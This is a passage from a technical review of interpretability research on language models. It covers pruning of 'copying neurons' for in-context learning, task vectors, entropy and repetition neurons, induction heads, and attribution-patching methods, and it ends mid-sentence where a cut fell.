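Llama 3 8B is the exception, with perplexity rising 12%, from 5.18 to 5.82. This means the geometric mean of the probability it gave the correct token fell by about 11%. That is a substantial deterioration for the model that gained least on ICLEval, and it doesn't fit well with Ali and colleagues' description of the tradeoffs as minimal. They don't separate the loss on repeated tokens from the loss on new ones, so the increase could reflect weaker copying or more general damage.

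Pruning the copying neurons changed both Llama models' MMLU scores by at most 0.3 points in each group of subjects. The GPT-2, Bloom and OPT models scored between 21% and 27% with or without pruning, about what guessing among four options would give, so the test can't detect a loss of knowledge in them.

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge answers to open-ended requests. Ali and colleagues ran Llama 2 on half of its test set, and the judge preferred the pruned model's answer to the unpruned model's 51.5% of the time. With about 400 requests, the standard error is 2.5 points, so this result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

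### Better task vectors

Ali and colleagues explain the higher accuracy by saying that pruning helps models recognise the task. Their evidence comes from task vectors. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model compresses its demonstrations into a single vector that represents the task, then applies that vector to the question. They tested this in two steps:

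1. Give the model demonstrations followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and save the residual stream at the last arrow after some layer $L$. The dummy question ensures that the vector contains nothing about the real one.
2. Run the model on the real question and an arrow, without demonstrations, and replace the residual stream at the arrow after layer $L$ with the saved vector.

They chose $L$ by trying different layers on a separate set of questions. Across seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters and 18 simple tasks, this procedure retained around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting. Without the vector or demonstrations, the models reached only 10–20%.

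The vector can override the demonstrations. When Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA demonstrations of naming the next letter but inserted the vector for upper-casing, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

Ali and colleagues extracted task vectors from pruned and unpruned models. They used OPT 2.7B and Bloom 560M for plurals and capitals, and GPT-2 Small and Bloom 1.1B for next letters and antonyms. They report that the vectors from pruned models gave higher accuracy, and conclude that the removed neurons had been interfering with task recognition.

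The second prompt in this test has no demonstrations, so the model can't copy a label from it, but labels can still get in through the vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single demonstration made by mixing the original ones. In the simplified transformers they analysed, it contains a weighted sum of the inputs and a weighted sum of the labels. A vector from an unpruned model might therefore carry more of "2" and "5" into the new prompt than one from a pruned model. Pruning could improve the vector by removing those labels without making its representation of the rule any clearer. To distinguish these explanations, one could count how often the model answers the new question with a label from the original prompt.

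It is also uncertain whether pruning changed the vector in OPT 2.7B, where the removed neurons are in layer 19 of 32. Hendel and colleagues got the best results from intermediate layers, and Dong and colleagues report that layer 13 is the best place to insert a vector in the Llama model they examined. Ali and colleagues don't report which layer they used. If it came before layer 19, removing the neurons could not have affected the vector, and any improvement must have come from how the pruned model processed it.

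Swapping vectors between the pruned and unpruned versions of a model would show whether pruning improves the vectors themselves. If a vector from the pruned model also helped the unpruned model, pruning must have improved that vector.

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if its accuracy is close to the model's few-shot accuracy and above the model's accuracy with no demonstrations. Applying this test after pruning would require the pruned model's few-shot accuracy, but Ali and colleagues plot few-shot accuracy only for the unpruned model. Since pruning also raised few-shot accuracy, the task vectors may not account for a larger share of it than before.

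Even a better task vector captures only part of in-context learning. Dong and colleagues show this with tasks that run in both directions, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →". Suppose the model applies the task by multiplying by a matrix $W$, and that $x$ and $y$ represent a lower-case letter and its capital. It needs

$$y = Wx \quad \text{and} \quad x = Wy$$

In this analysis, a single demonstration can produce only a rank-one matrix, whose outputs all lie on one line. Then $x$ and $y$ must also lie on that line, and the equations hold only if $y = x$ or $y = -x$.

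Results from Llama 7B matched the prediction. With ten demonstrations, the model changed letters to the opposite case with 100% accuracy, while a task vector reached 55%. For converting verbs to and from their "-ing" forms, accuracy was 80% with demonstrations and 41% with a task vector. On copying letters, a task vector did nearly as well as the demonstrations, as expected for the case $y = x$. Pruning might therefore improve task vectors without helping on tasks that need information from several demonstrations.

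### Does it have to be vowel counting?

Ali and colleagues repeated the search with two other proxy tasks: giving a word's antonym and naming the language a person speaks. The table compares the resulting gains, in percentage points, averaged over four tasks that change the form of a word.

| Model and number of shots | Vowel counting | Antonyms | Person to language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
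| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Bloom 560M, 2 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Bloom 560M, 4 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| OPT 1.3B, 2 | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| OPT 1.3B, 4 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

Removing the neurons helped whichever of the three tasks was used to find them, but vowel counting usually worked best. This may be because its labels never include the correct answer, which makes copying easier to detect.

If the neurons found with digits also cause copying in other tasks, they must do it indirectly, for example by changing what later attention heads retrieve. A neuron's output direction is fixed, so one that directly promotes "2" can't also promote "cats" when the labels are plurals.

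But transfer doesn't show that the different proxy tasks lead to the same neurons, because Ali and colleagues don't report how much the sets overlap. For a different behaviour, such overlap can be small. *Breaking Down Bias* (2025) located neurons associated with biased answers in several scenarios. The neurons for a scenario about leisure activities had only about 12–13% in common with those for one about purchases, and pruning worked less well as the contexts became more different.

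Alternatively, models may copy mostly because they can't tell what the task is. Ali and colleagues tested adding a task description, such as "convert verbs from present to gerund form", to the prompt. With two demonstrations, GPT-2 Small's average accuracy on the four word-form tasks was 31% with neither the description nor pruning, 35% with the description alone, 44% with pruning alone and 45% with both.

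Pruning therefore helped even when the prompt stated the task. However, GPT-2 Small was not trained to follow instructions and may have made little use of the task description. Llama 3 8B gained less from pruning when the prompt included a description: 3 points with one demonstration, 2 with two and nothing with four, where its accuracy was already 90%. Pruning helped about equally in OPT 1.3B and a version of it trained to follow instructions.

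They also fine-tuned three models on vowel counting, choosing the training settings that worked best on validation prompts. This left accuracy on the word-form tasks unchanged or slightly lower, while pruning raised it, so practice at vowel counting is not enough to produce the gains. But vowel counting has little to do with forming plurals, which makes this a weak comparison. A better one would be fine-tuning on a mixture of tasks whose correct answers never appear among the labels.

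### Other explanations for the gains

Pruning random neurons had almost no effect on average, which is the strongest evidence that the scores are meaningful. But Ali and colleagues matched only the percentage of neurons removed. They searched over layers and pruning rates for the scored neurons but not for the random ones, which gave the scored neurons an advantage. The comparison also seems to contain a labelling error, because the antonym results listed for Bloom 560M are identical to those for Bloom 1.1B in the main results.

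Even if the scores identify the right neurons, those neurons could be harmful for a reason other than copying. In their 2025 follow-up, Ali and colleagues hypothesise that some neurons make a model confident by exploiting patterns that don't carry over to new tasks. When they pruned up to 40% of one layer, accuracy rose on all six benchmarks in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In Llama 2 7B Chat, accuracy on SST-2 rose by 4.9 points, compared with 1.7 or less from pruning copying neurons in the balanced test on Llama 2 7B.

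The follow-up didn't look for copying, so these gains show that removing neurons can help for other reasons. They don't fully explain the earlier results, because the follow-up could use examples from each benchmark, while the original method had only vowel-counting prompts. The original method also gained less when its target was the most likely token.

Another possibility is that pruning biases models against the labels in the prompt. A model with this bias would do better on the validation prompts, because their labels are always wrong. The bias would reduce copying errors, help with plurals, and explain why the losses are mostly in tasks where the answer is often in the prompt. It is harder to reconcile with the gains in exact copying on ICLEval. If this explanation is right, pruning does reduce copying, but the pruned model might be no better at working out the rule.

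A more direct test would change what the model can copy and check whether the component's effect changes too. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) runs this test on attention heads, at a stage of training when models do worse than chance because they repeat a name. Replacing the heads improved predictions, and changing the name supplied to them changed the name they promoted. The study also found a direction in the activations that encoded duplication. Removing that direction made predictions worse, so a component associated with repetition may be helping the model avoid it.

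The equivalent test for copying neurons would be to change the label "2" to "7" and check whether activating the neurons now makes "7" more likely. Ali and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published independent replication of the pruning results, although I could easily have missed a small one. The 2025 follow-up comes from the same group and doesn't measure copying errors. Both the original paper and the follow-up cover models released up to 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method on much larger ones.

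## Which other neurons affect copying, and how do they interact with induction heads?

Researchers have linked at least five groups of neurons, including copying neurons, to repeating or following text in the prompt. Each group was selected by a different rule, so the same neuron could belong to several.

| Group | Selection rule | Intervention | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying neurons | high Integrated Gradients scores when the model repeats a wrong label | set weights to zero | few-shot accuracy usually rises |
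| Entropy neurons | large output weights with almost no direct effect on the logits | fix activations at an average | the model becomes more confident on repeated text |
| Repetition neurons | more active once generated text starts to loop | set activations to zero | less looping, but worse pattern recognition if the neurons are in late layers |
| Context-aware neurons | Integrated Gradients | strengthen the neurons | more answers follow the prompt instead of stored knowledge |
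| Context-induction neurons | more active when the prompt has demonstrations, and favour the answer they imply | insert activations from a prompt without demonstrations | a slight shift away from that answer |

### Neurons that change confidence

A model's output has high entropy, or uncertainty, when its probability is spread over many possible next tokens. Entropy neurons change this uncertainty with little effect on which token is most likely. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these neurons do this in GPT-2 Small and reports similar neurons in several other models, including Llama 2 7B.

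The neurons looked odd at first. Training penalises large weights, so their large output weights suggest that they do something useful. But multiplying those weights by the unembedding matrix gives nearly the same value for every token, and adding the same amount to every token's logit does not change the softmax output.

The explanation involves the final layer normalisation. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in it have almost no effect on the logits. They call these directions the effective null space of the unembedding matrix. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to it, which makes the residual vector longer without favouring any token. Normalisation then divides the whole vector by roughly its length. If $r$ is the part of the vector that affects the logits and $n$ is the part in the null space, then, leaving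 out constants,

$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{W_U\, r}{\sqrt{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2}}$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. A larger $n$ shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

Suppose $r$ has length 6, $n$ is zero, and "2" leads "3" by 5 logits. An entropy neuron that adds a vector of length 8 in the null space increases the total length from 6 to 10, so the lead shrinks to 3 logits. If only these two tokens compete, the probability of "2" falls from 99.3% to 95.3%, but "2" is still the more likely token.

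Direct logit attribution, which multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix, gives this neuron a score of about zero. To measure what that method misses, Stolfo and colleagues ablated six entropy neurons both as usual and with the normalisation divisor fixed at its original value. For some of the neurons, ablation with the fixed divisor had a small fraction of the usual effect on the loss. For 100 random neurons, the two effects were about the same.

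Integrated Gradients doesn't miss this effect if the gradients pass through the final normalisation. In the example, the neuron narrows the gap between the two probabilities by 0.08, so it would score −0.08 if the target were the signed gap between the copied label and the correct answer. Yet removing the neuron wouldn't change the model's answer. A neuron can therefore substantially affect the prediction shift without causing or preventing any copying errors.

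### How induction heads use an entropy neuron

Stolfo and colleagues also studied entropy neurons on repeated text, using 100 passages of 100 tokens from a web corpus and repeating each one. GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply in the second copy, as expected from induction, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

They then limited each neuron's activation in the second copy to its average in the first. For neuron 11.2378 (number 2378 in layer 11), this reduced the output entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident about the repetition. Limiting two of the other neurons slightly increased entropy, so the neurons don't all have the same effect.

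To test whether induction heads activate neuron 11.2378, the researchers disabled the three heads with the highest prefix-matching scores by forcing them to attend only to the start token. Disabling the top head alone greatly reduced the neuron's activation, while disabling either of the other two alone had little effect. With all three disabled, the activation fell almost to its level in the first copy. This is good evidence that induction heads in GPT-2 Small influence a neuron that works against overconfident copying.

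Stolfo and colleagues describe this as hedging. Lower confidence raises the loss slightly when the predicted token is right but reduces it a lot when the token is wrong. Like copy-suppression heads, the entropy neuron complicates ablation, because removing an induction head also lowers the neuron's activation.

### Context and stored knowledge

The induction result suggested that entropy neurons might also affect whether a model answers from its prompt or from its stored knowledge. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The answer "Italy" copies the prompt, "France" matches the model's stored knowledge, and any other answer does neither.

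They selected 12 entropy neurons in the last layer of Phi-1.5, less than 0.2% of that layer, and replaced their activations with averages over the dataset. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of 12 neurons. The table shows how often the answer switched:

| Original answer followed | New answer followed | Entropy neurons ablated | Random neurons ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
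| Neither | prompt | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Neither | stored knowledge | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Stored knowledge | prompt | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Prompt | stored knowledge | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Most of the increase in copying came from answers that had originally followed neither the prompt nor the model's stored knowledge. When the model had originally relied on stored knowledge, it switched to the prompt in only 0.4% of cases, barely more than with random neurons. The results support Tighidet and colleagues' claim that entropy neurons inhibit copying, but provide little evidence that these neurons determine which source the model follows when the two conflict.

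They report somewhat similar rates for GPT-2 (3.3%), Pythia 1.4B (2%) and Llama 3 8B (6.2%). In Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, ablating the entropy neurons changed more answers than ablating about 99% of the random sets. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1.4B, the figures were only 91% and 92.5%, so these results could more easily be due to chance.

The changed answers are also surprising, because the researchers always took the model's most likely token, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which is largest. In GPT-2, the normalisation also adds a constant vector after rescaling, which could change the top token when the largest logits are close. Llama's normalisation adds no such constant, so the changed answers in Llama 3 8B must come from the neurons' small direct effects on particular logits, and those effects are not what defines an entropy neuron.

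In *IRCAN*, Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) used Integrated Gradients to find context-aware neurons, which help a model use information in its prompt. They then strengthened these neurons to make models follow the prompt more. They report that this made models much more faithful to prompts that contradicted the models' stored knowledge, without impairing general abilities on six benchmarks.

Strengthening context-aware neurons can help in tests of knowledge conflicts, where the answer in the prompt counts as correct, while removing copying neurons can help with the vowel prompt, where none of the labels is the right answer. If the two groups were largely the same neurons, removing copying neurons should make models worse at retrieving facts from the prompt. Ali and colleagues found almost no change in retrieval from long prompts and small improvements in exact copying, which suggests that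 the groups have at least partly different functions.

### Neurons that respond to repetition

Language models sometimes get stuck generating the same phrase over and over. Repetition neurons become more active when this happens. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, looked for them mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,000 texts in which the model had fallen into a loop. They scored each neuron by the difference between its average activation in the 30 tokens after the loop began and in the 30 tokens before:

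$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\text{before}}$$

This rule doesn't use the neuron's effect on the output, so a high-scoring neuron may respond to repetition without causing it. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in late layers.

Doan and colleagues tested whether repetition neurons matter for in-context learning by asking the model to classify short sequences. For example, a 10-shot prompt might label "X H X H" as "Foo" because it has a repeating pattern, and "Z E W F" as "Bar" because it doesn't. They set 250 repetition neurons to zero in the early, middle or late layers. In a separate test, they ablated the 3% of heads (31 of 1,024) with the highest prefix-matching scores.

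The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after each ablation. Half of the sequences in each task had the pattern, so the overall change is the average of the changes for sequences with and without the pattern.

| Task | Late neurons: patterned sequences | Late neurons: other sequences | Late neurons: overall | Induction heads: overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated pair (XHXH) | −43 | +22 | −11 | −31 |
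| Repeated letter (VDDD) | −56 | +25 | −16 | −29 |
| Mirrored letters (XBVBX) | −68 | +43 | −13 | −19 |
| Fruit followed by animal | −38 | +5 | −17 | −25 |
| Vegetable followed by vehicle | −59 | +21 | −19 | −22 |

Much of the large drop in accuracy on patterned sequences comes from the model shifting towards answering "Bar", rather than losing its ability to recognise patterns, since accuracy on the other sequences rose. Overall accuracy fell considerably less, and on every task it fell more when induction heads were ablated than when late repetition neurons were. Ablating middle-layer repetition neurons reduced accuracy on patterned sequences by at most 7 points.

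When Doan and colleagues removed both the late neurons and the induction heads, accuracy on patterned sequences fell by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. They infer that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate repetition neurons. The result doesn't establish this, because if the neurons received all their information from those heads, removing the neurons as well should make little difference. Accuracy instead fell further than when only the heads were removed, which suggests that the neurons also receive information by another route, perhaps from induction heads outside the top 3%. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the neurons' roles only from ablations and recommend tracing activations.

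They also found that ablating the middle-layer neurons made loops less common with little harm to performance on other tasks. With five demonstrations, this ablation raised the model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on SST-2 film reviews from 0.889 to 0.896, while ablating the late-layer neurons lowered it to 0.857. BLEU, a measure of translation quality, fell by less than a point with the middle-layer neurons ablated and by about 4 to 12 points with the late-layer neurons ablated. So neurons selected by the same rule can have quite different effects depending on their layer.

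*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports a similar pairing in protein language models, which process chains of amino acids. Some neurons activated more strongly within repeated segments, and they appeared in roughly the same layers as induction heads. In the model ESM-3, keeping about 3% of the neurons in each MLP layer preserved 80–85% of the circuit's performance. The shared layers are consistent with the heads and neurons interacting but don't show that they do.

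### Neurons that respond to demonstrations

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts whose demonstrations teach a false rule. In one prompt, a user claims that the average force on an object is its mass times its final velocity, divided by time, and gives three worked examples. The prompt then asks for the actual force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, while the correct answer is 8. On 3,500 questions of this kind, Qwen3-4B Base gave the false rule's answer 54% of the time and the correct answer 21%.

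To find neurons that contribute to these mistakes, the researchers compared each prompt with a copy that had the same claim and question but no demonstrations. They recorded activations just before the first token where the true and false answers differ. They searched only layers 24 to 35, the last third of the model, and ranked neurons by

$$\text{score} = |O| \times S \times C$$

$S$ is the average increase in activation when the demonstrations are present, divided by its standard deviation. $O$ is the direct effect of that change on the logit difference (true answer minus false answer), averaged over prompts. $C$ is the share of prompts on which the activation changes in its more common direction. A neuron qualified only if $S$ was positive, $O$ was negative and $C$ was at least 60%. Because $O$ comes from direct logit attribution, this rule would tend to miss entropy neurons.

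Li and colleagues selected neurons using 486 false rules and tested them on 209 others. For each test prompt, they replaced the neurons' activations at the last position with those from the same prompt without demonstrations. They compared the results with those for five random sets of neurons from the same layers, matched approximately on the size of $S$.

| Neurons replaced | Change in the true answer's lead, in logits | Range for the five random sets |
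| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
| 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The selected neurons had a larger effect than any random set, and the effect grew with the number of neurons. The design is careful because it uses held-out rules and matched controls. But the effects are tiny, and the largest change, 0.069 logits, raises the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 7%. The estimates are also imprecise, since one of the standard errors is 0.035, about half that change.

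These neurons probably aren't copying neurons in Ali and colleagues' sense. In the force example, the demonstrated answers are 6, 6 and 35, so a model that answers "24" has applied the rule instead of repeating a label. On the vowel prompt, neurons that made the model more likely to follow the demonstrated rule would help it answer correctly. The word "induction" in these neurons' name means inferring a rule and doesn't imply a connection with induction heads.

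### Induction heads before and after pruning

Ali and colleagues directly measured how removing copying neurons affects induction heads. They took the top 2% of heads by induction score in Llama 2 and Llama 3, about 20 in each model, and measured how much those heads contributed to the output before and after pruning the neurons. They used 100 random prompts from their word tasks, such as forming plurals. For comparison, they also measured the 2% of heads with the lowest scores.

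Their method multiplies a head's output by a gate $\alpha$, which rises from 0 (the head is off) to 1 (the head works normally). The head's score is the gradient of the model's output $F$ with respect to the gate, added up along the way:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha}\, d\alpha$$

As with neurons, the scores depend on whether one gate moves at a time or several move together, which Ali and colleagues don't specify. They report these averages:

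| Heads | Llama 2 before pruning | Llama 2 after pruning | Llama 3 before pruning | Llama 3 after pruning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 2% by induction score | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.162 | 0.171 |
| Bottom 2% by induction score | 0.110 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that pruning suppresses neurons that bias the model towards copying regardless of context, rather than directly targeting induction heads. The induction heads' contribution scores increased slightly after pruning, which is evidence against the idea that pruning works by switching them off.

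However, the increases are only 6–7%, and in Llama 2 the bottom heads' scores also rose by about 3%. Before pruning, the bottom heads scored about 90% as high as the top heads, so this measure hardly separates induction heads from the heads that do the least induction.

Ali and colleagues also don't specify which output they used for $F$, so it is unclear what the heads were contributing to. If $F$ was the logit or probability of the correct answer, the heads became slightly more helpful after pruning. If it was the logit or probability of a label in the prompt, they promoted copying slightly more. If it was the probability of whichever token the model chose, the scores could have risen just because the pruned model was more confident. Some of the top heads may also carry function vectors, so their contribution could have increased for reasons unrelated to induction.

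A sample of 100 prompts is small for detecting such a slight change, and Ali and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied. If the change after pruning had a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, the standard error would be 0.005, and Llama 2's increase of 0.008 could plausibly be due to chance.

An average can't identify a circuit, even if more prompts make it more precise. The same increase of 0.008 could come from all 20 heads changing slightly or from one head gaining 0.16 while the others stayed the same. The average also doesn't show whether the pruned neurons sent information to the heads, received information from them or did neither. Establishing a circuit would require changing what passes along a particular connection and observing the effect on copying.

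### Before, after or separate from the heads

Copying neurons could relate to induction heads in three ways. They could come after the heads and amplify the labels the heads have retrieved. They could come before the heads and influence where the heads attend or what they retrieve. Or they could act through a separate route, such as the heads that carry function vectors.

Activation patching could distinguish these arrangements. One would record the heads' outputs on a prompt where the unpruned model copies, then run the pruned model on the same prompt and insert the recorded outputs. One would also test whether pruning still reduces copying after the heads have been ablated. In the simplest versions of each arrangement, the results would be:

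| Arrangement | Does pruning change the heads' outputs? | Does inserting the original outputs bring copying back? | Does pruning still reduce copying without the heads? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons after the heads | no | no | no |
| Neurons before the heads | yes | yes | no |
| Separate route | not in a way that affects copying | no | yes |

The last test only works if the model still copies to some extent without the heads, because otherwise pruning would have no copying left to reduce. A real model could also combine the arrangements, so the results might fall between these rows.

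The location of the pruned neurons limits how they could interact with induction heads. In GPT-2 Small, they are in layer 0, so they can't amplify the output of the three induction heads that Stolfo and colleagues disabled, which are in layers 5 and 6. In OPT 2.7B, they are in layer 19 of 32, so they could come after some induction heads. Mamba has no attention heads, so pruning must work there in a way that doesn't involve induction heads.

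Evidence from GPT-2 Small also makes it less likely that a small set of neurons controls the induction heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ranks neurons by how strongly their output weights connect to the queries, keys and values of five induction heads. Four of the five were each among the three heads in their layer with the weakest input from neurons. Ablating the top 100 neurons removed less than 1% of the model's gain from induction. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of neurons.

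Ali and colleagues removed only about 154 neurons from this model. Those neurons probably have little effect on induction, unless they affect the heads through other components. A small effect would fit the finding that pruned models can still copy exact strings.

*Weight Patching* (2026) reports results on one task that are consistent with early neurons supplying information, middle-layer heads collecting it and later neurons producing the answer. Ablating the later neurons quickly destroyed performance, and restoring them recovered much of it. The early neurons had a strong effect only when enough of them changed together. If copying works similarly, the neurons that Ali and colleagues removed may have different functions in different models, because they were in early layers in some models and later layers in others.

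Any patching test would also need to control for disruption. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes an experiment on two-step questions, including one where the model must identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before it can answer "Scar". Inserting the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character changed the answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while inserting those of 12 random neurons never did.

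This is weaker evidence that the neurons represent the intermediate answer than it looks, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically removed 85–92% of the original answer's lead. Much of the effect therefore came from disturbing the neurons. A test of copying neurons should likewise compare activations from a prompt with a different label against activations from an unrelated prompt.

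### Do the groups share neurons?

None of these studies measures how much its group of neurons overlaps with another, and there may be no published comparison. Some overlap is impossible because the neurons are in different layers. In GPT-2 Small, the copying neurons are in layer 0 and the entropy neurons are in layer 11. Ali and colleagues didn't prune the last layer in any model for which they report a layer, so the neurons they removed from those models can't include last-layer entropy neurons.

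Copying neurons and repetition neurons seem more likely to overlap, since both are connected with repeated text. Ali and colleagues don't report which layer they pruned in the Llama models, so we can't tell from the published results whether the two groups overlap. A comparison would also have to allow for chance overlap. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so two random sets of 5% of a layer's neurons each would share about 36.

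Even a large overlap wouldn't prove that the neurons cause both behaviours. One could test this by removing the repetition neurons and counting copying errors on the vowel prompts, then removing the copying neurons and counting how often the model gets stuck in a loop.

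## Could other attribution methods find copying components more reliably?

Other attribution methods might find copying components more reliably, but nobody appears to have tried most of them on copying neurons. Several newer methods correct known faults in gradients or Integrated Gradients, and they usually do better on tests on circuits that researchers already understand. Whether they would find better neurons to prune depends on which faults affect the search for copying neurons, and some of the corrections would hide certain copying neurons.

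### Faster patching and what it misses

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching without running each patch. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ on the vowel prompt and $a'$ on a copy of the prompt in which the label "2" is now "7". The estimated effect of inserting $a'$ is

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\, \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

where $M$ is the output of interest, such as the probability of "2". If the activation falls from 3 to 1 and the gradient is 0.05, the estimate is a drop of 0.1. With $a' = 0$, the formula estimates the effect of ablation from a single gradient, whereas the search for copying neurons averages 20.

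The method's appeal is its speed. According to Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every component. He calculates that the method is about 30,000 times faster for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommends it for generating hypotheses, and found that it works reasonably well for small activations such as a head's output but badly for the whole residual stream.

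Researchers can catch false positives by checking the highest-scoring components with real patches, which takes only an extra run for each. This check misses false negatives because their scores are too low for them to be selected. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two common causes of false negatives and address both in a modified method, AtP\*.

One cause is saturated attention. Suppose a head gives one position 99.3% of its attention because that position's score is 5 higher than its only competitor's. A patch that lowers the score by 6 would reduce the attention to 27%. But the gradient at the starting point is so small that a linear estimate gives a fall of only 4 percentage points. AtP\* recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

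The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron directly adds 1.0 to a logit, while its effect on later layers subtracts 0.9. The true total is 0.1, but if the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is close to zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. A 32-layer model therefore needs 32 extra backward passes.

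Kramár and colleagues report that attribution patching clearly beat the other fast methods they tried and that AtP\* improved on it further. In an example with Pythia 12B, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. The evidence about cancellation is less clear. Among the neurons that the layer-blocking step fixed, two of the three worst false negatives had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

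Neither correction is perfectly suited to finding copying neurons. The softmax correction applies only to queries and keys, so a layer-0 neuron that influences a later head's query would still get the ordinary, possibly misleading, gradient. Blocking layers does help with neurons, but taking absolute values removes the sign. A neuron that opposes copying could then rank as high as one that causes it, and pruning the opposing neuron would increase copying.

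Their check for missed components would also transfer easily to the search for copying neurons. After patching the top-ranked components, they patch random subsets of the rest and use the results to put a statistical bound on how large any missed effects could be. Ali and colleagues didn't report such a check on the neurons their search ranked low.

### Errors that arise later in the network

The gradient can also be wrong because of how the rest of the model responds to a patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to this response and add a second-order term to correct for it:

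$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{corrected}} = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H\, \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation, $g$ is the gradient, and $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. The first term is the original estimate, and it may be unreliable if the second term is large relative to it. For example, if the first term is 0.10 and the second is −0.08, the ratio of their sizes is 0.8 and the estimate is unreliable.

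Estimating this correction from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function takes little compute, but Zhang and Wang found that it gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own and almost uncorrelated with it.

The correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and dividing the patch into several steps takes more. On Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. In the hardest setting on smaller models, the correction was more accurate than Integrated Gradients and used less than a third of the compute.

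Zhang and Wang estimate that Integrated Gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more. Yet in their 2025 follow-up, Ali and colleagues scored all 458,752 gate neurons in Llama 3.1 8B in 4.68 seconds per example. Scoring each neuron separately would have required about 98,000 gradient calculations a second, even with one step per neuron, so they must have scaled many neurons together, although their formula scales one at a time. If they also scaled neurons together in the original search for copying neurons, the absolute value in the target would have reversed the sign of the gradients on part of the path, as explained earlier.

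The second-order correction brings the estimate closer to the effect of patching one component by itself. This correction doesn't help with redundant neurons, because patching one of them alone has no effect.

### How researchers score a circuit

The remaining methods mostly compete on faithfulness, which measures how well a selected set of components reproduces the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues keep the circuit $C$ intact, replace every other component they are studying with its average activation, and calculate

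$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is an output such as the lead of one answer over another, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ means that all the components have been replaced. Suppose "2" leads "3" by 4 logits in the full model, by 3.6 with only the circuit intact and by 0 with everything replaced. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

They also measure completeness by replacing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. If "2" still leads by 0.4, the score is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

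Edin and colleagues use related measures that test a whole ranking. For comprehensiveness, they remove items cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, and average the fall in the output, so a larger number is better. For sufficiency, they remove the lowest-ranked items first, and a smaller fall is better.

### Avoiding flat regions

Integrated Gradients can give inaccurate scores if many of its steps land where the gradient is close to zero. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for connections between components. The earlier method, EAP-IG, moves in a straight line between activations from two prompts. On one connection examined in the paper, the gradient was almost zero over the first and last fifths of that line.

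EAP-GP instead chooses its path as it goes. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output $G$ towards its output with the corrupted activation $x'$:

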